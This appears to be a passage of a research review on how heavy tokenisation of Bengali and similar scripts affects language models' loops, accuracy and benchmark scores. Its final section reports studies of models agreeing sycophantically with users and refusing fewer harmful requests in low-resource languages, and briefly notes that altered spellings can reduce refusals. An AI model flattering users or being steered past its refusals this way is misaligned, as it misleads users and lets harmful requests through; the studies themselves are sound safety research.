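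The simplest explanation is that a longer sequence gives a loop more chances to start. A 200-word Bengali answer takes about 1,580 tokens with Llama 3's tokeniser and 800 with Tekken. If every token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a loop, 14.6% of answers would loop with Llama 3's tokeniser and 7.7% with Tekken. As with byte errors, though, the chance probably varies between tokens.

A loop could also be harder to leave when a model takes more steps to write each word. *One Byte, One Token* offers this explanation for a model that writes every Chinese character in three steps. It suggests that once a short cycle has begun, each step is nearly certain, so the model rarely leaves the cycle. The paper reports such cycles but does not test the explanation separately.

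A third possibility is that a token such as E0 A6 carries so little meaning that the model relies more on copying the pattern of the preceding tokens. Xu and colleagues found that meaningless strings of words reinforced themselves less than real sentences did, which counts slightly against this conjecture.

Finally, nearly every Bengali letter starts with the same two bytes, so heavily split text keeps repeating the same tokens even when nothing is wrong. One repeated token can start self-reinforcement. *Penalty Decoding* found that this effect is stronger for short runs of tokens than for long ones, so loops of a single sign might be more likely than loops of whole phrases. The vowel sign া has the bytes E0 A6 BE, and a model that kept repeating them would write াাাা. If it left out the last byte each time, the reader would see a row of replacement characters. But a model trained on enough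 Bengali should learn that E0 A6 recurs in normal text, and these experiments did not examine whether this repetition starts loops.

### A speech model that could not write Bengali

The most direct claim that splitting causes this kind of failure comes from speech recognition. In *Tokenizer Transplantation*, Hasan and Rahman (2026) adapted Moonshine, a small English speech model, to Bengali. Moonshine's encoder converts sound into vectors, and its decoder uses them to write text one token at a time.

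Moonshine's developers trained it on about 200,000 hours of speech and took its tokeniser from Llama 1 and 2 (Jeffries, King and colleagues, 2024, *Moonshine*). That tokeniser suits English, but Hasan and Rahman measured 9.16 tokens per Bengali word with it, close to the 9.59 Pramod found for TinyLlama, which uses the same tokeniser.

They first trained the 61.5-million-parameter version, Moonshine Base, on Bengali speech for 21 epochs, or passes through the data. The recordings came from Lipi-Ghor, an 882-hour collection that Hasan, Labib and colleagues assembled from YouTube in *Make It Hard to Hear, Easy to Learn* (2026). The training error settled, but the model still did not write coherent text. Hasan and Rahman call this "autoregressive collapse", meaning the model breaks down when it has to continue from its own output.

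They then replaced the tokeniser with the one from BanglaBERT, a Bengali language model. Its WordPiece vocabulary contains many whole Bengali words and word parts. The decoder couldn't reuse its vectors for the old tokens, so it started with random vectors for the new ones. The encoder kept what it had learned about Bengali sounds. The researchers trained the model for seven more epochs with large adjustments to its parameters, then continued with adjustments a tenth as large.

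The table gives the published results. Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. Character error rate is the same calculation for characters.

| | Old tokeniser | BanglaBERT tokeniser |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per Bengali word | 9.16 | 1.30 |
| Word error rate | "near 100%" | 21.54% |
| Character error rate | not given | 10.79% |

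The new tokeniser shortened the sequences by 85.8%. The adapted model also did about as well as a version of Whisper Medium trained on Bengali, which had a word error rate of 21.28% and a character error rate of 11.18% with more than twelve times as many parameters. (The conference's listing of *Tokenizer Transplantation* gives 20.4% for the adapted model's word error rate instead of 21.54%.)

The "near 100%" figure is a poor baseline because it is for a smaller model, Moonshine Tiny, on different recordings, 22 hours of audio from a Bengali speech competition. Hasan and Rahman credit the figure to Hasan, Labib and colleagues, who gave no error rate and wrote only that Moonshine did very poorly. The difference in recordings matters because Hasan, Labib and colleagues' Bengali-trained versions of Whisper Medium had word error rates of about 31% or more on the competition audio. Moonshine Base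 after its 21 epochs with the old tokeniser would be a more relevant baseline, but Hasan and Rahman give no error rate for it.

The study doesn't count repetition loops either. Incoherent text can contain loops, but it can also contain wrong words or stop too early. The study therefore documents a failure to write Bengali, of which loops are only one possible form.

### Was it the vocabulary or the extra training?

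The model received more training after the change of tokeniser, so part of the improvement could come from the extra training. The researchers did not give a second copy the same training with the old tokeniser, which they would have needed to do to separate the two effects.

Extra training alone is unlikely to explain everything, because the old version had already trained for 21 epochs and its training error had settled. The later training also began with larger adjustments and a new set of token vectors, either of which might have helped the decoder out of a bad state.

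A limit on output length may also have contributed. Jeffries and colleagues capped Moonshine's output at six tokens per second of audio to prevent repetition. A ten-second clip can therefore produce at most 60 tokens, enough for about 46 Bengali words with the new tokeniser but only six or seven with the old one. Hasan and Rahman don't say whether they kept this limit. If they did, the old version would have left out most of the words even without a loop.

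Other Moonshine models have learned to write non-Latin scripts without a tokeniser made for those scripts. In *Flavors of Moonshine*, King, Sabra and colleagues (2025) trained separate 27-million-parameter models for six languages, all with a general tokeniser that they describe as GPT-2's. On one standard test, the Korean model had a character error rate of 8.9% and the Japanese model 17.9%. GPT-2's vocabulary covers so few three-byte characters that the Korean model must have written many of its characters in pieces.

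King and colleagues had far more data, with 72,000 hours of Korean and 53,900 of Japanese, compared with 882 of Bengali. The two studies together suggest that a tokeniser suited to the script may reduce how much speech a small model needs, but isn't the only way to make the model work. Even in English, Jeffries and colleagues found that Moonshine repeated tokens on clips shorter than a second, such as a single "Yes", and suspected that its training data contained too few such clips.

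The Bengali result may not carry over to chat models. Moonshine's decoder has to match its text to a recording, and losing its place in the audio can cause errors that have no equivalent in a chat. A chat model with 8 billion parameters is also about 130 times as large as Moonshine and has usually learned from much more text.

### A large model converted to single bytes

*One Byte, One Token* uses a model closer to a chat model and splits text as far as possible, into single bytes. The researchers started with Qwen3.8-27B, which has 27 billion parameters and about 248,000 vocabulary entries. They removed every token longer than a byte, leaving 256 byte tokens and 128 places for special tokens, and continued training on Chinese and English only.

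They then tested the original and the converted model in 22 languages. In each language, the models had to copy a sentence, translate a sentence from Chinese and answer a question about a capital city. They counted a language as kept if at least 90% of the letters in both the translation and the answer were in the right script and neither looped. They ran the test with and without "thinking", in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

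| Languages out of 22 | Original, no thinking | Original, thinking | Bytes, no thinking | Bytes, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence copied exactly | 22 | 21 | 22 | 22 |
| Question answered correctly | 22 | 22 | 13 | 14 |
| Language kept | 21 | 22 | 11 | 13 |

In the Indian languages, among others, the byte model's translations turned into loops or jumbles of unrelated words. When asked in Hindi for the capital of India, it answered "Hindi". Letting the model reason before answering restored its performance in Greek, Korean, Ukrainian and Indonesian, but made Vietnamese and Arabic worse, because its reasoning looped until it hit the length limit, leaving no answer.

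The researchers blame missing training data rather than the use of bytes. They point out that the model could still copy sentences in all 22 languages, so it could read and write the bytes of every script, and that the additional training had included only Chinese and English. They did not test this explanation by adding text in the languages the model had lost. Copying is also much easier than translating, because the correct bytes are already in the prompt.

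The list of languages gives their explanation some further support. When it answered without thinking, the model lost Indonesian and Swahili, whose letters take one byte each, but kept Japanese, most of whose characters take three. So bytes per letter can't be the whole explanation. Neither can missing data, at least not in a simple way, because the model also kept Russian and Arabic without any additional training. The original model may have been better at those languages to begin with.

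The test was also small, with three tasks per language, and its token limits put the byte model at a disadvantage. Both models had the same limit, which was 512 tokens for a translation with thinking turned off. For the byte model, that is only about 170 Hindi letters. The researchers treated reaching the limit as one sign of a loop, so they may have counted some long but normal translations as loops.

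### Reasoning that never ends

Some of the byte model's outputs ran to the length limit without repeating anything. An earlier trial version reached the limit without giving an answer on 34 of 198 difficult science questions, compared with none for the original model. About half of these outputs were true loops, such as endless line breaks. In the rest, the model kept reconsidering its reasoning in new words. The researchers think it had never learned when to stop such long reasoning, because no training example showed it.

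Bytes are only one cause of this failure. With thinking on, the final version ran to the limit in 43 of 100 cases when it had to delete a word from an English sentence, and the original model did so in 36. On the main set of tests, also with thinking on, the byte model reached the limit no more often than the original.

The measured rate of repetition also depends on how repetition is defined. The researchers found a repeated run of eight units in 46% of the byte model's answers, but counting only loops and whole repeated sentences gave 4% to 6%. The usual penalties on repeated tokens did not help, because nearly every common byte recurs within a few steps of normal text. Such penalties can also do harm with ordinary tokenisers. *Robust Long-Form Bangla Speech Processing* (2026) reports that strong penalties blocked words that Bengali speakers do say twice.

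The model could still spell accurately with single bytes. When asked to copy 12,126 Chinese characters twice, it got one of the 24,252 wrong, while the original model got three wrong. Valid but wrong characters appeared when the software drew bytes at random. For example, the superscript came out as a currency symbol, and a multiplication sign came out as a geometric shape.

### Symbol loops in Bengali and Hindi chats

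None of these experiments counted symbol loops in an ordinary Bengali or Hindi chat model. The Hindi failures in *One Byte, One Token* come from a model that had its vocabulary removed and was then trained only on other languages. To measure the effect of splitting, researchers would need to train two otherwise identical models on the same Bengali text with different tokenisers, then count the loops in answers with the same number of words.

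A screenshot of a chat full of identical symbols can't show how often the failure happens, and the model may not have written the repeated symbols. *One Byte, One Token* describes doubled Chinese characters that appeared on the screen because the display software sent some text twice while it waited for the rest of a character's bytes. The doubled characters disappeared when the whole answer was requested at once.

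## Does heavy splitting make answers less accurate?

A model can write fluent Bengali and still get the answer wrong. Models usually do worse on Bengali questions than on the same questions in English, and some researchers suspect that splitting is partly responsible. In *Too Late to Train, Too Early To Use?*, Mahfuz, Dey and colleagues (2025) tested models such as Llama 3 and GPT-4 on Bengali tasks and warned of "potential performance degradation" from inefficient tokenisation.

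Splitting could lower accuracy in at least two ways. A model has to combine several tokens to get the meaning of a Bengali word, whereas many English words are a single token. Splitting also reduces the amount of text in a fixed number of training tokens. At the average token lengths that Bhowmik and colleagues measured, ten billion tokens hold about 22 gigabytes of Bengali text with Llama 3's tokeniser and 44 gigabytes with Tekken.

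Other causes would produce the same low scores. Models learn from far less Bengali than English. Bhowmik and colleagues compare about 30 billion Bengali tokens in Sangraha, a large collection of Indian-language text, with around 2 trillion English tokens in another collection, Common Corpus. Models may also see few Bengali examples in instruction tuning, the later training that teaches them to follow requests, so a model that knows the answer may not give it in the form a test requires. Many Bengali tests are machine translations, and a bad translation can make a question impossible to answer. Scoring software can also reject a correct answer because of how the model wrote it.

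### Why a correlation cannot separate these causes

A language with little text on the web tends to get few merges in the tokeniser and little training in the model. Its fertility will be high and its scores low, even if neither affects the other. In this invented example, the score depends only on the amount of training text and falls by ten points each time that amount shrinks tenfold:

| Language | Training text | Tokens per word | Score |
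|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 GB | 1.3 | 80% |
| B | 100 GB | 2.5 | 70% |
| C | 10 GB | 4.0 | 60% |
| D | 1 GB | 8.0 | 50% |

Splitting has no effect on these scores, yet the correlation between tokens per word and score is −0.96, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. On a straight line fitted to the four data points, the score falls by about four points for each extra token per word. A developer might therefore give language D a better tokeniser, but that would not raise its score.

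To isolate the effect of splitting, researchers have to change the tokens and keep everything else the same. They can give one model the same text in different tokens, or train several models on the same data with different tokenisers. Researchers have done both, but most of the evidence on Bengali comes from comparing finished models.

### Ten models on the same questions in two languages

Bhowmik and colleagues gave ten open-weight models the English and Bengali versions of eight benchmarks, which cover school science, mathematics, general knowledge and everyday reasoning. A GPT-based model judged whether each response matched the correct answer. The average score was 0.79 in English and 0.63 in Bengali.

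The table gives each model's average over nine sets of questions, because one benchmark has an easy and a hard set. The gaps are rounded separately.

| Model | Vocabulary | English | Bengali | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3 | 0.657 | 0.353 | 0.304 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3 | 0.669 | 0.496 | 0.173 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3 | 0.843 | 0.748 | 0.095 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3 | 0.845 | 0.745 | 0.100 |
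| DeepSeek-R1 70B | Llama 3 | 0.935 | 0.879 | 0.057 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen 2 | 0.793 | 0.490 | 0.303 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | Qwen 2 | 0.908 | 0.767 | 0.141 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Qwen 2 | 0.856 | 0.767 | 0.089 |
| Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B | 0.627 | 0.328 | 0.299 |
| Mistral Small 24B | Tekken | 0.806 | 0.681 | 0.125 |

The first five models split Bengali identically, but their gaps range from 0.304 to 0.057, so something other than the tokeniser must cause most of that variation. Model size is the clearest candidate, because the gap shrinks from the smallest Llama model to the largest and from the smaller Qwen model to the larger one. Training also matters. The 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model is Llama 3.3 70B with further training on worked-out reasoning, and its gap is little more than half that of the original.

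Mistral Small needs half as many tokens as the Llama models for the same Bengali text, but its gap is larger than those of the 70-billion-parameter Llama models. It is also about a third of their size, so this comparison doesn't rule out a benefit from its tokeniser. Splitting could lower the Bengali scores of every model in the table, with larger models making up for more of the loss.

The gap between English and Bengali scores for Llama 3.1 8B is probably too low. The model scored 0.122 on the English mathematics questions and 0.477 on the Bengali ones, which suggests a fault in the English test. Without that benchmark, its gap is about 0.24, the same as Qwen2.5 7B's. Qwen's gap is no smaller even though its developers list Bengali among its training languages and Meta does not for Llama. But these lists don't show how much Bengali the training data contained.

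Across the 90 combinations of model and question set, the correlation between fertility and the judge's score was −0.23, which means fertility statistically accounts for about 5% of the variation in scores. The evidence is weaker than 90 combinations would suggest, because the ten models share four vocabularies and their fertility values repeat. The combinations also differ in model family, model size and task difficulty.

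In the first version of *Evaluating LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities for Bengali*, Bhowmik and colleagues reported that models did worse when their tokenisers split the input heavily. In the revised version, they give the same correlation as −0.23 and write that they do not interpret it as an effect on performance. Citing the paper as evidence that splitting lowers Bengali accuracy therefore relies on a claim they have withdrawn.

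The newest models in the table date from January 2025, and none of the studies described here tests the frontier models of 2026 in Bengali. The gap narrows as models get larger, which suggests that it is smaller in the frontier models, but it probably remains in some languages. The recent models in *Language Equality has a Price* still scored 10% lower in the median language than in English, even though most of the languages were European and had far more training text than Bengali.

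### When a correct answer counts as wrong

The size of the Bengali gap depends heavily on the scoring method. Besides the judge, Bhowmik and colleagues used exact match, which counts a response as correct only if it begins with the right option or answer. They also measured the response error rate, the share of responses that don't begin with any of the permitted answers. A response that explains its choice before naming it fails exact match and counts as a response error, even if the choice is right.

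Qwen2.5 72B shows how much this can matter. These are its results on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about elementary science:

| Measure | English | Bengali |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.960 | 0.336 |
| Judge | 0.966 | 0.790 |
| Response error rate | 0.008 | 0.582 |

The judge marked 79% of the model's answers to Bengali science questions correct, but exact match counted few of them because they were often in a form that the scoring software didn't accept. Across all nine question sets, the model scored 0.295 lower in Bengali than in English under exact match and 0.089 lower under the judge, so format failure accounted for about 70% of the exact-match gap.

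Exact match can also understate a model's performance in English. DeepSeek-R1 70B writes out its reasoning before it answers, and this broke the required format in 49% of its English responses but only 20% of its Bengali ones. As a result, its Bengali score was 0.18 above its English score under exact match, but 0.057 below it under the judge. Mistral 7B scored 0.048 on the English version of OpenBookQA under exact match and 0.678 under the judge. The first version of the paper concluded from exact-match scores like this that Mistral did badly in both languages, and Bhowmik and colleagues have corrected that too.

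Splitting might make a model less likely to follow a format, but it is not enough on its own to cause format failure. Llama 3.1 8B missed the format in 66% of its Bengali responses on OpenBookQA, while Llama 3.1 70B, which receives the same tokens, missed it in 1%.

The judge makes mistakes too. On HellaSwag, where a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a text, seven models scored between 0.58 and 0.91 in English under exact match but 0.35 to 0.42 under the judge. Bhowmik and colleagues suspect that the judge rejected short answers that named an option without repeating its text. Leaving out HellaSwag raises the average gap from 0.169 to 0.192. Qwen2.5 72B's gap is then 0.247 under exact match and 0.116 under the judge, so format failure still accounts for more than half of its exact-match gap.

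No human systematically checked the judge's decisions or the translated questions. GPT-4o-mini sometimes left out answer options or repeated words in its translations, and although the researchers retranslated the cases they found, others may remain. A faulty translation lowers the Bengali score under both methods, so some of the remaining gap may come from the test rather than the models.

### Studies that link splitting to wrong answers

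*The Token Tax* reports a much stronger association than the one in Bengali. The researchers used AfriMMLU, a set of 9,000 multiple-choice questions that professional translators put into 16 African languages. For each of ten models and five subjects, they fitted a straight line through the languages:

accuracy = starting value + slope × tokens per word

All 50 slopes were negative, so accuracy tended to be lower in languages with higher fertility. The association was statistically significant in 24 cases, and in 12 after correction for the number of tests. In those 12, accuracy was 8 to 18.5 percentage points lower for each extra token per word.

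The 50 results are not independent, because they all come from the same languages. If one language has both little training data and high fertility, it pulls all 50 lines downwards. The researchers acknowledge that high-fertility languages tend to have less training data, and that they did not separate the two effects.

The steepest line cannot describe how extra tokens affect accuracy in general, because it predicts an impossible score for Bengali. That line, for Llama 3.1 405B on microeconomics, has a starting value of 0.953 and a slope of −0.185. It predicts 58% accuracy at two tokens per word and −51% at the 7.9 tokens per word that Llama 3's tokeniser uses for Bengali. The much smaller Llama 3.1 70B scored 65% on a Bengali version of MMLU, the general-knowledge benchmark from which AfriMMLU takes its questions. A line fitted to African languages need not hold for a language split this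 heavily, but the Bengali score shows that a model can learn to use heavily split text fairly well.

The association also varied with the subject and the model. The average slope was −0.135 for microeconomics and −0.036 for a set of questions about world statistics, partly because models did less well on the statistics questions even in English and so had less accuracy to lose. Of the 12 results that remained significant after the correction, nine came from the smaller models Phi-4, Pixtral 12B and Qwen2.5 32B, and none came from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or DeepSeek R1. DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V3 have the same base model and tokeniser, but the average gap between English and the African languages was 23 points for R1, which reasons before it answers, and 34 for V3.

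Pawar, Apte and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Words, Broken Performance*, avoided differences between languages by using only English. They tested four models on seven tasks, including factual questions, mathematics and programming, and asked whether the texts that models got wrong contained worse splits than the ones they got right. Their most successful measure gives every split word a penalty:

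penalty = weight × average of (1 − probability of each token, given the text before it)

The weight is 2 for common nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and 1 for other words. If a tokeniser splits a common noun into two tokens with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.9, the penalty is 2 × (0.8 + 0.1) ÷ 2 = 0.9. A word that is not split has no penalty.

The highest penalty in each text was significantly larger for wrong answers in 17 of the 28 combinations of model and task. Chance alone would produce one or two such results. Counting the split words instead gave a significant difference in 12 combinations. Models with smaller vocabularies, which split more words, showed the effect on more tasks.

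This design removes the largest confounding factor in *The Token Tax*, but word frequency remains a confounder. Tokenisers split rare words more often than common ones, and models have learned less about rare words whether or not they are split. The penalty makes this problem worse because it rises when the model assigns a word a low probability. A question about an obscure river could have a high penalty and a wrong answer simply because the river's name seldom appeared in the training text.

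In one example from Pawar and colleagues, Phi-3.5-mini gave a wrong answer about ostriches when the prompt said they "bury" their heads in the sand, and a right one when it said "hide" instead. The model's tokeniser splits "bury" into "b" and "ury", but swapping the word also changes the sentence in other ways. Pawar and colleagues claim only a correlation and describe splitting as one weak cause among many.

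### The same text in different tokens

Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, changed how text was split without changing the text. A tokeniser always splits a given text the same way, called its canonical tokenisation, but its vocabulary usually allows many other splits. The toy tokeniser splits "hugs" into "hug" and "s". Its vocabulary also contains "h", "ug", "u" and "g", so someone could bypass its merge rules and give the model "h", "ug" and "s", or all four letters separately. These are non-canonical tokenisations of the same word.

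The researchers did this to whole test questions, including the instructions and answer options. They compared the canonical tokenisation with one chosen at random from all possible tokenisations and with splitting the text into single characters. The main experiment covered 27 languages, six benchmarks and three models. The last two columns give the average drop as a percentage of the canonical score.

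| Model | Canonical score | Drop with random tokens | Drop with single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.9 | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.7 | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74.4 | 9.9% | 20.9% |

The wording, the model and its training were the same in every condition, so the new tokens must have caused the drop. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation. Zheng and colleagues had earlier found that models handle such changes well in English, but Ghosh and Jyothi's results show that this does not hold for all languages.

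They left Bengali and Kannada out of the main experiment because Qwen's canonical tokens for these languages are already close to the maximum number. An average Bengali sentence has only about 3,400 possible tokenisations under Qwen's vocabulary, compared with roughly 10⁶⁴ under Gemma's. In a separate test, they used school science questions with four answer options, so guessing would score about 25%:

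| Language and model | Canonical | Random | Single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali, Gemma 3 12B | 65.6% | 53.8% | 47.0% |
| Bengali, Qwen3-8B | 57.7% | 52.6% | 53.0% |
| Kannada, Gemma 3 12B | 56.7% | 44.6% | 39.6% |
| Kannada, Qwen3-8B | 47.4% | 44.1% | 43.8% |

Splitting Bengali at random lowered Gemma's score by 18% relative to canonical tokenisation, almost twice the average drop for the main languages on the same benchmark. Qwen's score dropped less, but its tokeniser already splits Bengali so heavily that random splitting could not make it much worse. The smaller drop therefore does not mean that Qwen handles splitting better.

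Part of the damage could come from the extra length. To test this, Ghosh and Jyothi repeated the science questions with new tokenisations that were at most 5% longer than the canonical ones. English accuracy hardly changed (88.0% to 87.9%), but Hindi fell from 66.9% to 62.5% and Nepali from 57.6% to 50.8%. They conclude that most of the gap remains when length is controlled.

Their figures support a weaker conclusion. The averages match those of Qwen3-8B, which lost about 6.5 points with random tokenisation and 2.8, less than half as much, when the random tokenisation was also close to the canonical length. This difference does not measure the effect of length exactly, because a tokenisation close to the canonical length also tends to contain more of the canonical tokens.

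Using these results to explain ordinary Bengali scores raises a more serious problem. The models had trained almost entirely on canonical tokens, so every other tokenisation was unfamiliar as well as more heavily split. Qwen's normal tokenisation also splits Bengali heavily, but Qwen learned Bengali from those tokens. The experiment therefore shows that a sudden change in the splits can lower accuracy, but not that a model does worse because it has always read a language in small pieces.

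Gemma's results also suggest that less splitting would not close the gap by itself. Its vocabulary joins far more Bengali letters than Qwen's, and its canonical Bengali score is eight points higher. But that score is still 17 points below its 82.7% average in the main languages. Ghosh and Jyothi did not separate the effects of vocabulary and training data, so their results don't show how much of the eight-point difference is due to the tokeniser.

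### Training the same model with different tokenisers

Unfamiliar tokens are no longer a problem if each model trains with its own tokeniser from the start. For *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026) trained 123 models with 54 tokenisers. The main models had 1.27 billion parameters and trained on the same collection of text in 31 languages, including Bengali.

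Their main measure was how well a model predicts text, not how often it answers correctly. Perplexity would be misleading here because it averages over tokens, and the tokenisers produce different numbers of them. The researchers instead used bits per byte:

bits per byte = −(sum of log₂ of the token probabilities) ÷ number of bytes

The Bengali word চন্দ্র has 18 bytes. If one tokeniser splits it into eight tokens and the model gives each a probability of ½, the total is 8 bits. If another tokeniser keeps the word whole and its model gives that token a probability of 1/256, the total is also 8 bits. Both models score 0.44 bits per byte, where lower means better prediction, but their perplexities per token are 2 and 256.

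Changing the tokeniser affected the result in every language by more than the random differences between repeated training runs. Results varied most for Chinese, followed by Bengali and Korean. They tended to vary more for languages with a smaller share of the training data (correlation −0.52). Leaving a language out of the text used to build the tokeniser made prediction worse in all 31 languages.

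This is good evidence that a poorly suited tokeniser harms a model's command of a language, but it does not show how much of the harm comes from having to combine small pieces. Each model trained on about the same number of tokens, so models whose tokenisers split the text more heavily saw less of it. Developers with a fixed budget would face the same disadvantage, but more training could make up for some of it.

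However, less splitting did not always help. When Meister and colleagues gave languages with little training data a larger share of the text used to build the tokeniser, prediction in those languages got worse. One possible reason is that the model needs enough examples to learn each new token, and these languages may not have them. Meister and colleagues conclude that the value of extra vocabulary depends on how the model is trained.

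von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026), in *Alignment without Transfer*, looked inside the models for an explanation. They trained 39 models with one billion parameters on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, either singly or in pairs with English. Every vocabulary had 64,000 entries, but the researchers built some of them from text in 419 languages, which left few entries for each, and others from only 20, five or two.

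These models process text in a series of 16 layers. The model for English and German reliably matched sentences with their translations by layer 10 with the two-language tokeniser and by layer 11 with the five-language one, but not until layer 13 with the 419-language one. Correct answers to factual questions also became readable in earlier layers when the tokeniser was built for five languages. Both results fit the idea that a model uses some of its layers to put split words back together, although the researchers did not test this directly.

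A better tokeniser did not help the models use English to learn another language. Von Rad and colleagues compared models trained on one language, such as Arabic, with models trained on the same number of tokens in that language plus English. On average, the effect of adding English differed by less than half a percentage point between the four kinds of tokeniser. English helped French and made almost no difference to German, but it slightly harmed Arabic and Chinese with every tokeniser. At least in these small models, splitting alone therefore does not explain the difficulty of sharing knowledge across scripts.

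Experiments that measure accuracy directly give less consistent results. *Latent Core Tokenizer* (2026) compared seven tokenisers on three Arabic benchmarks and found average accuracies between 41.8% and 42.7%. Guessing would score about 36%, and when models do only slightly better than chance, their scores are weak evidence of which tokeniser is best.

*MoTo* (2026) tested models on addition problems written in 21 languages and found that the most heavily split text sometimes led to more accurate answers. One tokeniser split everything into single bytes, while others had learned their merges from all the languages together. In languages with complicated number words or word forms, the models with shared merges were much less accurate than the one that read single bytes. Models with separate merges for each language did as well as the single-byte model or better. The result shows that where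 a tokeniser cuts a word can matter more than how many pieces it makes, though addition is a narrow task in which a badly placed split can hide a digit or part of a number word.

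## Does heavy splitting weaken refusals and other safety behaviour?

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but most of the examples in this training are in English, and models refuse less reliably in languages with little text on the web. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) found that three models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages such as English and Japanese, but only 43.9% in low-resource languages such as Burmese and Swahili.

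Some researchers suspect that the tokeniser is partly responsible for weaker refusals. They think it splits a harmful word into pieces that mean little by themselves, so the model recognises the harm less well and its training to refuse does not take effect. The splitting is easy to measure, but the larger Llama models answer many Bengali questions correctly despite it, so they must recover much of the meaning from the pieces. The rest of the explanation is harder to test because heavily split languages also tend to have little training text and few safety examples, either of which could reduce refusals by itself.

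### Agreeing with the user in 38 languages

The most direct claim that the tokeniser is at fault comes from research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, tested six models with 7 to 24 billion parameters. Their prompts cover 33 topics, from diet to illegal activities. In each prompt, a user states an opinion and asks the model to agree. The researchers wrote one answer that agrees and one that disagrees or refuses, then used machine translation to produce versions in other languages.

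The models did not write any answers in this test. The researchers calculated a score for each of the two prepared answers:

score = average of log(probability of each token, given the text before it)

The model counted as sycophantic if the agreeing answer had the higher score. The table gives the share of such cases in 19 high-resource languages, 14 low-resource languages (including Bengali and Kannada) and five languages almost absent from instruction tuning (Assamese, Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Odia).

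| Model | High-resource | Low-resource | Almost absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

Every model was more sycophantic in the last group than in the first. However, a model that could not tell the two answers apart would pick the agreeing one about half the time, so rates of 55% to 57% may reflect poor understanding rather than a strong tendency to agree. Guessing explains the worst cases less well, because several models favoured the agreeing answer more than 70% of the time on dangerous topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao.

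Shah and colleagues also measured fertility and plotted it against sycophancy for each model. They report strong positive correlations for the general-purpose models but not for Gemma 3 or Sarvam-M, a model for Indian languages. They call fertility a driver of the problem and describe part of their results as "causal evidence", but they measured only an association. They did not change the tokeniser, and they do not report whether the association remains among languages with similar amounts of training data.

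Their regression predicts sycophancy from a language's resource group, family and script, but it leaves out fertility, so it does not fill this gap. Adding family and script increased the share of variation explained by 18 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. This increase is less impressive than it sounds, because 13 of the 18 scripts used by the 38 languages occur in only one language. A regression with a separate term for each script can fit those 13 languages exactly, whatever the cause of their scores.

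The fertility figures are also unreliable for Khmer, Lao and Burmese, which don't always put spaces between words. These three languages make up most of the group with the highest sycophancy.

Splitting can change the sycophancy score without changing the model's preference. Suppose a model gives a word a probability of 1/8. As a single token, the word has a log probability (base 2) of −3. If the tokeniser splits it into three tokens and the last two are certain given the first, the log probabilities are −3, 0 and 0, which average −1. The word is just as probable, but its score is higher. An answer with more heavily split words can therefore score higher than the other for reasons unrelated to safety. This could raise or lower the measured sycophancy, depending on which answer contains such words.

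Shah and colleagues base their causal claim about tokenisation on Sarvam-M and Gemma 3. Neither model was much more sycophantic in the low-resource languages than in the high-resource ones, which they attribute to tokenisers that handle Indian scripts well. They also say that both models received training aimed at those languages, which could have the same effect. Because they compared only finished models, they can't separate the effect of the tokeniser from that of the training.

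Researchers reported in 2025 that altered spellings which change how a tokeniser splits words can also reduce refusals. A model might miss the harm because the words are split differently or because the spelling is unfamiliar.

### Harm that the model detects but does not act on

If splitting hid the harm in a request, the model's internal state should look much the same for harmful and harmless requests. Aziz, Hanif and Koto tested this in Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. From one layer of each model, the researchers took the vectors that represent harmful and harmless prompts in ten high-resource languages, and calculated:

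direction = average vector for harmful prompts − average vector for harmless prompts

They scaled the direction to length 1. A new prompt's harmfulness score is the dot product of its vector with this direction, so a higher score means the vector extends further towards the harmful side.

Aziz and colleagues applied the same direction to prompts in 23 languages. They measured how often a randomly chosen harmful prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, which would happen half the time by chance. In most languages this happened more than 85% of the time, and in some of these the model still refused few harmful requests. The models therefore represented a difference between harmful and harmless requests even when they answered the harmful ones.

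Harmful prompts scored lower on the models' internal harmfulness signal in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. In an invented example, a model refuses any prompt that scores above 4. Harmless English prompts score 1 and harmful ones score 5, while harmless Burmese prompts score 0 and harmful ones score 3. The scores still separate the two kinds of Burmese prompt perfectly, but the model refuses neither. When researchers strengthened the signal, refusals in low-resource languages often recovered, though these languages needed a larger increase than the others.

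This is good evidence that the models can recognise harm in these languages at least to some degree. Heavy splitting might still be one reason the signal is weaker, but too little training text could explain it just as well. Aziz and colleagues grouped languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, and the groups do not match the number of bytes per character. Chinese and Japanese are in the high-resource group although most of their characters take three bytes, while Swahili and Yoruba, which use Latin letters, are in the low-resource group.

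The size of the drop also depended on the model. The refusal rate fell from 94.5% to 70.3% in Gemma, from 83.5% to 32.5% in Llama and from 85.6% to 28.8% in Qwen. The models differ in tokeniser, size and safety training, any of which could explain why some dropped more than others.

### The same Bengali requests in Latin letters

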